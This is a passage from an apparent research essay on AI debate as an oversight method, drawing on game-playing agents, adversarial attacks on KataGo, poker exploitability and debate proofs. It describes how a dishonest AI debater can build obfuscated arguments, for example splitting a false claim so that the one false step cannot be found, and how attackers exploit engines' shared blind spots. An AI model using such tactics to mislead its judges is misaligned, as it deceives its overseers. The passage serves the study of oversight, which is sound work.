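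Square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. After that, whenever the opponent takes squares from one, the first player takes the same number from the other. In the 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 games that Kong and colleagues print, self-play agents had discovered this strategy and carried it out without a mistake.

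Nobody knows a comparably simple strategy for rectangular boards, and winning first moves are rare. Two of the 90 possible first moves win on the 9 × 10 board, and one of 110 wins on the 10 × 11 board. Agents trained on these boards got the first move wrong in all 60 test games on each board. Over whole games, they kept the win in 60.9 percent of winning positions on the smaller board and 47.4 percent on the larger.

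The test counts any move that keeps the win as correct, so these figures don't measure how quickly the agents win. The agents made most of their mistakes early. In the 10 × 11 game that Kong and colleagues print, they got the first three moves wrong. After that they found a winning move every time one was available, but few squares remained by then.

The agents trained even less than in Connect Four, with ten rounds of 700 games for each board. Still, the same method and a similar amount of training produced correct play on a 10 × 10 board and failed on a 10 × 11 board. Whether self-play will master a game therefore depends less on the game's size than on whether it has a short solution rule that self-play can find by chance.

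### Adding the right answers to training

Kong and colleagues then added a term to the training error that pushes the policy network towards the solver's correct moves in each training position the solver could label. They left the search unchanged, and the value network still learned from the results of self-play games. The agents improved, in some cases dramatically.

| Game | Training | Games with no error | Correct moves in games | Correct moves in random positions |
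|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | self-play only | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | with solver labels | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9 × 10 | self-play only | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9 × 10 | with solver labels | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10 × 11 | self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10 × 11 | with solver labels | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

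In each comparison, the networks had the same design and the same number of self-play games, so they could represent much better strategies than self-play alone had taught them. In Connect Four, labels delayed the first mismatch from an average of 0.9 moves to 5.3, but every game still had at least one.

The agent with labels on the 10 × 11 board is close to being a champion without being an expert. It played perfectly in all 60 games from the starting position but chose a losing move in six of the 35 winning positions reached by random moves. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play may never reach such positions, so the agent had little practice with them. Self-play games are also a weaker test than games against a determined opponent, who could choose unusual replies.

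A debate on an unanswered question has no such labels. Nobody can mark the correct next statement without already knowing how the argument should go, and if a solver could do it, the debate would be unnecessary. Developers can train on questions with known answers, but knowing the answer is not enough to identify the statement that would best support it against a skilled opponent.

### Nim and the problem of partial knowledge

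In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To tell who is winning, a player can write each heap's size in binary, one above the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, that player can win by taking counters from one heap so that every count becomes even.

Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

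| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The counts for eights, twos and ones are odd, so the player to move has to change those three digits in a single heap. Only the heap of nine has a one in the eights column. Changing its digits from 1001 to 0010 leaves two counters, so the only winning move is to take seven from that heap. Any reply makes at least one count odd again, and the player can repeat the procedure until no counters are left.

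Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-type agent on a game that starts from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and has only 3,840 positions. In the starting position, the agent gave the winning move a probability of 97.9 percent. In the position above, it gave 97.4 percent to taking eight counters from the last heap, which loses. Its value network correctly rated that move as very bad, but after more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move, taking seven, only about nine times (0.00021 percent of the total). The policy network had given that move such a low probability that its exploration bonus was tiny.

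The agents became much worse as Zhou and Riis added heaps:

| Heaps | Positions | Value network picks the right winner | Policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | somewhat better than random |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | about as good as random |

Guessing would also be right about half the time. In the opening position with seven heaps, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly over the 49 moves, and four million simulations did not single out a winning one. (By the binary rule, one of the three moves that Zhou and Riis list as winning is wrong: the right move in the heap of nine is to take three, not seven. The other two are correct, and neither received much more than 1 percent of the search.)

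Even so, the seven-heap agent's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before it levelled off. A developer who looked only at those matches would have seen steady progress. Developers training debaters could be misled in the same way if they measured progress by how often new debaters beat old ones.

The difficulty comes from parity, whether a number is odd or even. Suppose one heap has two counters, and each of a hundred other heaps has either one counter or none. The only winning move is to reduce the first heap to one or zero, whichever makes the total number of counters even. A player who has checked 99 of the other heaps has no better idea which to choose than a player who has checked none, because the last heap can reverse the answer. In chess, counting the pieces on half the board gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Neural networks learn through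 small adjustments that each improve their predictions a little, but a parity rule that leaves out even one heap predicts no better than chance.

The same example shows how an agent can be a champion without knowing the rule. If all hundred small heaps start with one counter, the agent only has to memorise taking both counters from the first heap. Every later move must take exactly one counter, so the agent can't go wrong.

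Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether parity was the problem. In the first, they replaced the networks for the five-heap game with lookup tables that had a separate entry for every position. The table of moves was about 80 percent accurate, roughly twice as accurate as the policy network, so much of the problem was in how the network generalised. But a fifth of the table's answers were still wrong in a game with fewer than 4,000 positions, which suggests that self-play also contributed to the errors.

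In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. Optimal play is then to take one counter at a time to make the supply last. The agent learned this within ten rounds of training. This is weaker evidence about parity, because "always take one" is an easier rule than almost any other.

The networks' basic design does not prevent them from playing Nim well. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write every weight of a small network directly from the rules, without any training. The network for Nim played every position correctly. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) proves that one restricted family of networks, those with a fixed number of layers and a fixed range of weights, cannot play Nim perfectly at every size. Riis stresses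 that the proof does not cover ordinary networks, and that it concerns what a network can represent, not what it will learn in training.

Riis also shows that the task becomes easier if the network sees the previous position. A player who has just made every count even need only see which digits the opponent changed and change the same digits in some heap. In the example, taking seven leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2. If the opponent takes one counter from a five, only the ones column changes, and the player can restore it by taking the first heap's only counter. With 20 heaps and a million labelled examples, a network that saw both positions learned to make such replies, while one that saw only the current position did poorly. Riis does not show that self-play would discover this method without the labels. Kong and colleagues gave their Chomp agents the three most recent positions, but this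 did not help, perhaps because a move in Chomp changes the board in a less simple way.

Parity is less of a problem in chess. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero on a position built to imitate a small game of Nim. The policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 percent and the winning one 20.7 percent, but the value network identified the winning move and the search switched to it almost immediately. The calculation was short enough for the search to reach its consequences.

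Debates probably vary in the same way. In an informal argument, a debater who understands most of the considerations will usually argue better than one who understands few, so training can reward gradual improvement. A dispute about a long exact calculation may be more like Nim, because a single mistake can change the answer, and a verdict of "win" or "loss" gives no credit for correct steps.

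## Opponents trained to find an engine's weaknesses

In 2022 researchers trained a program that beat KataGo in almost every game, although most amateurs can beat the program. Nobody could have predicted this from error rates like those measured in chess and Go endings. Those rates are averages over positions chosen by researchers, self-play or chance, whereas an opponent like this one steers the game towards positions the engine gets wrong.

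### Freezing one player and training the other

Nobody can compute the best response to a Go engine, but a developer can train an approximate one. Timbers and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Freeze the engine, so that it follows the same strategy from then on.
2. Train a new network whose only goal is to beat it. Because the engine no longer changes, it is just part of the attacker's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies.
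3. When the attacker searches, predict the engine's replies with the engine's own network instead of assuming good play.
4. Count how much the attacker wins.

The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a perfect best response may win much more than the attacker does. In Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards, the exact exploitability is known, and neural attackers reached 86 and 93 percent of it against two weak players.

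In chess, the attacker learned to exploit a copy of AlphaZero from early in training but failed against later versions. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. Yet that copy of AlphaZero, even with search, could not beat Stockfish above level 5, so better opponents existed that the training run had not found.

### From a scoring quirk to a real misjudgement

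The early successes in Go depended on how computers score the game. Human players agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, but computer rules usually leave every uncaptured stone on the board. Timbers and colleagues' attacker led AlphaZero into final positions that people would have scored as wins for AlphaZero but the computer scored as losses. The researchers' best guess is that AlphaZero had encountered such positions only at the start of its training and had since forgotten that they were losses. Irving and colleagues worried about the same kind of forgetting in debaters that no longer encounter lies.

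In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues began with a similar trick against KataGo. Their attacker secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early. The attacker then also passed, which ended the game, and KataGo received no points for the territory with stray stones in it. This worked in 99.9 percent of games. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics card, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

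KataGo had trained under these rules, so passing was a real mistake, but it was easy to fix. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then attacked the repaired engine. A new network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so they first trained it against an early version. As it began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions, and then to versions using more search. The resulting attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones around a small group, surrounds the ring from outside, and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo loses these games because it misjudges whether its stones can survive, not because of a scoring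 convention.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human. With 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and it still lost most of its games. The last two figures come from short matches and could each be wrong by ten points or more, but the decline from 97 percent is too large to be chance. More search helps only slowly here, as in the chess fortresses. Giving the attacker more than about 600 visits did not help it.

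With perfect play one colour always wins, so a player who takes each colour equally often has an average game value of 0.5. If the attacker split the colours evenly, KataGo scored 0.027 against it at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

The attacker otherwise plays Go poorly. Amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Some theorists had argued that cycles like this should become rare in Go as players get stronger. The trick is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 percent of the time without computer help, once after giving it a nine-stone head start.

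### Attempts to repair KataGo

A contributor to the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that some extra training would remove, or it might have so many misjudgements that a new attacker could always find another. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each time training a fresh attacker against the defended engine.

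KataGo's developer had already introduced the simplest defence. Since December 2022, a small fraction of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, have started from hand-made positions that contain the dangerous rings. This worked against the original attacker. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 94.1 percent of games. But retraining the attacker restored much of its success, and further retraining also worked against later networks.

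For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the updated KataGo.

The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that this rule would fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go engine from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

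| Defence | Attacker | Engine's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, May 2023 | original, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
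| Nine-round arms race | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | original, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2023 figure comes from Wang and colleagues, and the 27 percent from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the later study.

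All but one of these attackers still win by capturing a ring. The rings differ in size and in what lies inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but an engine that has learned to handle one version can fail on the next. The exception is the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, though the rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this error even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. So the truth seems to lie between the forum contributor's two possibilities: there is one large family of related errors, which retraining removes a piece at a time, and at least one error outside it.

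The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker used less than 5 percent of the defended engine's computation and did well when the engine searched with 512 visits, but its win rate stalled at 4 percent when the engine used 4,096. The original attacker, by contrast, had quickly gone from beating KataGo without search to beating it with a lot of search.

But that 4 percent is only a lower bound on how often the engine can be beaten, and a lower bound can be far below the true rate. A developer who had run only this attack would have concluded that the engine was nearly safe with 4,096 visits, yet the final attacker from the arms race won 42 percent of its games when the engine used sixteen times as much search. Weak attackers had also made KataGo look robust during the arms race. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly, but the final attacker beat those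 versions of KataGo as well, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck.

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less computation because it searches directly for situations in which a given player does badly, without training an attacker. It could supply many more examples to train on. But such a situation adds to the player's exploitability only if an opponent can bring it about, as a trained attacker has to do.

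Newer designs may be less vulnerable, but the tests so far have been undemanding. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probability of a successful attack fell from 70 to 24 percent with a mix of convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers measured this on 24 recorded games by the original attacker and did not train a new attacker. KataGo's early defence also did well on this kind of test.

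KataGo began switching its self-play to new transformer networks in August 2026. Its published ratings for them come from games between its own networks, which cannot reveal a weakness that all of them share. No published study seems to have trained an attacker against the new networks. They may well resist the known attacks, since the project has been adding positions to the training games for years, but the vision transformer's losses are a reason not to attribute any resistance to the new design alone. On its *Extra Networks* page, the project warns that one network, apparently tuned to beat other superhuman programs, might be fragile in unfamiliar situations.

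### Poker, where researchers measured exploitability

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, and proves that its exploitability is almost zero. A perfect opponent would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it on average. After playing twelve hours a day for 70 years, that opponent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of being behind.

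Cepheus's strategy came from an algorithm called CFR+, a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. For every decision a player could face, the algorithm keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it was using. If the regrets at one decision are 3 for calling, 1 for raising and −2 for folding, then on the next pass the strategy calls three-quarters of the time, raises a quarter of the time and never folds. CFR+ also resets the negative total to zero, so folding returns as soon as it does better than the current strategy. Bowling and colleagues made 1,579 passes over the entire game, which took 4,800 processor cores more than two months.

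They could also compute the exact exploitability of older programs and compare it with their results in matches against Cepheus. Both columns are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to a perfect opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

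Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than Polaris 2008 had, but was almost twice as exploitable. Playing even a nearly perfect opponent is a poor way to find a player's weaknesses, because an equilibrium strategy protects the player who uses it but is not designed to exploit the other side's errors. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses at random only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

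In no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount, the competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested lost more than three big blinds per hand to an attacker called local best response. The attacker keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. After each action by the program, it updates these probabilities based on how likely the program was to act that way with each hand. It then makes the bet that would earn the most if nobody bet again.

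One of their tests separates two possible causes by using a program that distinguished every possible hand but had planned for only a few bet sizes. When the attacker had to use those same sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although a perfect opponent under the same restriction would have won 0.09. When the attacker could choose from 56 sizes, it won 2.4 big blinds per hand. The program was close to equilibrium in the small game its developers had solved, but an opponent could beat it heavily by using bet sizes that game left out. The attacker's loss in the first case is another example of an attack failing against an exploitable player.

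The contrast with Cepheus comes from coverage rather than the algorithm, since the leading no-limit programs used relatives of the same one. Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, few enough for Cepheus to store a strategy for each and revise all of them on every pass, whether or not good players would ever reach them. Its developers could also compute a true best response to its strategy and keep training until that response could win very little. No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so its programs must treat many situations as the same. KataGo's network likewise has to generalise from the positions that self-play happens to reach. Debate resembles these larger games because a debater can say anything.

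### When both players share a blind spot

If both debaters use the same network, as Irving and colleagues propose, they are likely to overlook the same things. KataGo's history supports this objection. KataGo had trained for over 15,000 GPU days before the ring attack appeared, and self-play had not found it, even though each side could predict the other's moves with their shared network, the same access Wang and colleagues gave their attacker. Rings are rare in ordinary games, and when both sides rate a ring as safe, neither has a reason to aim for one or avoid it.

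Giving the debaters different networks might not be enough. The vision transformer had a different design and learned only from its own games, yet it developed the same weakness. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 percent of its games to the original attacker, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since playing a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium, but did not test either in Go.

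A shared blind spot may also do more harm in debate than in Go. If KataGo loses a ring of stones in self-play, the loss affects the score, so the network has at least one example to learn from. If neither debater can see the flaw in an argument, neither will point it out to the judge, who may then reward the wrong answer, and training would reinforce the error.

Defenders of debate can reply that training continues. Each debater is rewarded for beating the other, so when one finds a weakness, training reinforces the attack and then the defence. The Go experiments partly support this. KataGo learned to beat each particular attacker with little compute, and in the arms race it kept beating the earlier ones. The KataGo project also spent months retraining a network on 9 × 9 positions, including many that its main networks had misjudged. That network is now one of the project's strongest on 9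 × 9 boards, though it has probably forgotten how to play on other sizes. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of compute.

But ordinary self-play did not produce those attacks. Researchers had to freeze KataGo and train a separate opponent against it, which took much more compute than the defence, and after nine rounds of attack and defence a new attack still worked. The researchers could tell from the score when an attack had succeeded. Developers who train an attacker against a debater will know only that it persuaded the judge. If nobody can answer the question being debated, they may be unable to tell whether the attacker exploited a flaw in the debater or in the judge.

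## What proofs about debate require of limited players

The proof that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE covers only debaters who never make a mistake. Later proofs cover debaters with limited computing power, but each assumes that an honest debater can work out certain things. Some of these assumptions require much less than optimal play, while others require more than researchers have measured in any trained game player.

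### How mistakes add up over a debate

In the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice states how many primes lie in a range, and each round halves the range in dispute. For example, Alice might claim that seven primes lie below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
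| 1 | 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. He had to choose the right half four times. If he had disputed the range 0–7 in the first round, Alice would have been defending a true count and could have won.

Twenty rounds are enough for a range of about a million numbers. Suppose the honest player has a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake in each round, mistakes are independent, and the opponent punishes every one. The honest player then has a 0.997²⁰, or about 94 percent, chance of finishing all twenty rounds without a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 5 percent per round, this falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Both error rates are realistic for a trained network. Without search, Leela erred in 0.23 percent of four-piece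 chess positions and in about 5 percent of the drawn positions with queen and rook against queen.

A real opponent would also make mistakes. If Bob disputes the wrong half, Alice has to give true counts from then on, and she loses her advantage as soon as she gets one wrong. Let e be the chance that the honest player errs in a round while winning, and f the chance that the dishonest player does so. After T rounds, the honest player is winning with probability

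f/(e + f) + e/(e + f) · (1 − e − f)ᵀ

With e and f both at 5 percent, this gives 56 percent after 20 rounds. That is better than 36 percent, but as debates get longer it falls towards 50 percent, which is no better than a coin toss.

The calculation also assumes that every round is equally hard, but a dishonest Alice decides where to put her error. If she spreads it over both halves, Bob can dispute either one. If she puts all of it in one half and is off by a single prime, he has to find out which half is wrong.

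| Play over 20 rounds | Chance that the honest player wins |
|---|---|
| errs in 0.3% of rounds, opponent never errs | 94% |
| errs in 5% of rounds, opponent never errs | 36% |
| both players err in 5% of rounds | 56% |
| errs in 0.3% of rounds, except for three where it has to guess | 12% |
| has to guess in every round | about 1 in a million |

An average error rate measured on ordinary questions would barely show the three bad rounds in the fourth row. If the honest side wins less than half the time, training rewards the wrong answer more often than the right one.

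### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can create rounds like these deliberately. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the flaw.

A simple example is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes, is itself prime. The honest debater can run a fast test that proves it is not. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and RSA-2048, choosing X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could factor the number by repeatedly halving the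 range, and much of today's encryption depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the proof that the fast test works, by saying that one of its steps must be wrong but it is unclear which. The judge then hears two long arguments, and each debater says the other's has a hidden flaw. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than factoring. They found no such difference in the physics debates. The honest arguments there were also long and depended on many steps. Two had about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

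Barnes and Christiano also give a way to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, because the second is false if A is true and the first is false otherwise. She can split each of them in the same way, and after ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, without needing to know which one.

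These are the hard positions of debate. Bob would win with optimal play by disputing the false claim at every step, but finding that claim may be infeasible. As in Nim, partial knowledge helps very little, because Bob may verify a thousand of the claims without reaching the false one. Alice's task is easier than that of KataGo's attackers, because she can build a hard position from a recipe, while they needed a lot of training to find positions that KataGo misjudged.

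One reader of the post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Someone replied that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend before a judge. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may only have a feeling that one approach will get messy.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would probably expose a flaw. This is true of arguments short enough to check completely, and of arguments robust enough that the conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were wrong. Later protocols each rely on one of these two cases.

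### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol in which the debaters write out everything:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever the computation calls for human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
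3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

If solving the problem takes T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. If Bob is honest, he can repeat the computation and point to the first step where Alice's version differs from his.

This removes most of what makes optimal play hard, because Alice makes one long statement, Bob makes one reply, and neither has to look ahead. But Alice has to be extremely accurate, because the guarantee covers opponents who can find any mistake. With 1,000 steps and a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake in each, she would write a flawless transcript only 5 percent of the time. Unlike a chess player, who cannot take back a move, she can correct earlier steps before submitting the transcript, but checking helps only with the kinds of mistake she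 can recognise.

A second version of the protocol allows for people who disagree with each other. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and has to exclude those with clear methodological flaws. For each study, she estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would call it flawed. If Bob objects to an estimate, the judge polls people to check it. The proof requires that if each probability changes by at most some small amount, the chance of a final "yes" changes by at most K times that amount. An average of many answers meets this condition with K around 1, but a test of whether an odd number of people said "yes" fails it, because one changed answer reverses the result.

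The published constants show how much accuracy the proof assumes. With K equal to 1, the judge rejects any estimate that differs from the poll by 1/600 or more, and the poll needs about 20 million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the number of human judgements constant because it does not grow with the length of the computation. They probably did not try to make that number small, and a practical version could use looser limits. They acknowledge that the theory may assume AI systems understand human judgement better than they do.

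The main limitation is that Alice must be able to write out the argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the same work, explains why this may be impossible. A model might learn a quick rule of thumb from its training data, while the only justification a person could follow might be about as long as the training data. Alice could instead write the argument in large steps and expand only the one that Bob disputes, but this would bring back obfuscated arguments because she could include large steps that neither debater can check.

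The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of the kind she relies on. In the RSA example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own choosing and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Because he already knows the factors, he would catch her if she only pretended to know the answer. This works for factoring because it is easy to make up a problem along with its solution. For other problems, including some based on cryptographic hash functions, making up a solved example is as hard as solving one. The fresh copy could also say it doesn't know, and a reply under the post concedes that nobody has worked out when that answer should count against Alice.

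### Bob estimates and Alice chooses

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks the claim into q subclaims. She also says whether Bob's estimate for the claim was too low, too high or about right.
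3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice gains if Bob's new estimates imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite. The amount depends on the size of the gap.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. After d levels, a person judges the last claim directly.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factor in any of ten ranges. Bob says that each range has a 10 percent chance of containing the smallest factor. If Alice knows no more than he does, she has to pick a range at random and say that his estimate is too high. If a person could check the range at once, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so on average she would gain nothing. Bob therefore only has to be as uncertain as Alice is, and doesn't have to factor the number.

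The protocol gives an honest Alice a way to beat a Bob who assigns low probabilities to true claims, provided her argument is stable. An argument step is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. So if Bob's estimate for the conclusion is far off, his estimate for at least one subclaim must be off by at least 1/ρ times as much. Alice picks that subclaim, and the reward grows by a factor of ρ at each level to make up for the smaller error.

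Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published studies support some conclusion. If she says that 66 do, 17 of those would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, and ρ is about 4. If she says that only 50 do, a single error reverses it, and ρ is 50. For a 99-step proof in which every step has to be correct, ρ is 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters could write mathematical arguments as machine-checked proofs and use debate for claims supported by many pieces of uncertain evidence. The definition of stability in their original 2025 paper contained an error, which three of the current authors found and corrected.

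The theorem also requires provability, which means Alice can correctly answer the original question and every subclaim that might come up. If provability and stability hold on nearly all questions and both debaters play close enough to equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The 5ε consists of 2ε for questions where one of the two conditions fails, ε for imperfections in Bob's estimates, and up to 2ε for players falling short of their best responses.

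"Nearly all" and "close enough" have exact meanings in the theorem, and both are very strict. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and neither player may be able to gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by switching strategies. For arguments with ρ = 4 and a guarantee of 95 percent correct answers (ε = 0.01), the limits are:

| Levels of argument (d) | Alice's payoff for a correct answer | Largest gain from switching |
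|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/64 | 0.00016 |
| 5 | 1/4,096 | 0.0000024 |
| 10 | 1/4,194,304 | 0.0000000024 |

At five levels, the payoff for a correct answer is tiny compared with the last round, which alone can be worth as much as 1. Even Jones's nearly perfect Hex player has an exploitability of at least 0.14. At five levels, Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim on all but about two questions in a million. These conditions are sufficient for the proof and may not be necessary in practice, but the theorem doesn't apply to any player about as accurate as the game engines.

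The proof also gives Bob a large amount of computation. His strategy is a circuit (a network of simple operations) that may consult Alice's strategy at every step, and its size is at most proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where n is the length of the question and η is the allowed error, here ε/ρ^(d+1). Take three subclaims per step, five levels, ρ = 1.5, a question of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.01. Ignoring the constant of proportionality, the formula gives about 50 trillion. The whole argument has only 3⁵ = 243 final claims, so at this size Alice could simply write it all out. The protocol is meant for arguments far too large for that, but the factor 2^(3q) still limits each step to a handful of subclaims. A vote among 99 studies would have to be split into many smaller steps. Training might find a much smaller Bob than the one in the proof.

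The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but any safety case for debate would have to show separately that training produces one. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, and each correction uses the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure.

The proofs do offer a way to tell whether training has worked: developers could look at Alice's average payoff. If Bob is playing well, that payoff stays high only if Alice usually answers correctly. But it would also be high if Bob were too weak to expose her errors, just as weak attackers made KataGo look safe.

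### One strategy for every opponent, or a new one for each

The protocols also differ in the kind of guarantee they give. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest player has what researchers call a dominant strategy, a single strategy that succeeds against every opponent. Leaving a multiple of three is a dominant strategy in the game with counters.

Prover-estimator debate gives Bob a weaker guarantee, based on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) responds to it. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who does well against her, but no single Bob is guaranteed to do well against all of them.

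This matters in training because both players keep changing. A Bob who has learned a dominant strategy can keep using it whatever Alice does next. If his strategy depends on knowing Alice, he has to catch up after each change, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times each time Alice is updated. This resembles freezing KataGo and training an attacker against it. In the Go experiments, attacking took far more computation than defending. The honest Bob is in the attacker's position, so his task takes more computation than Alice's.

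Li and colleagues restore the stronger guarantee with a later protocol that works for the same stable arguments:

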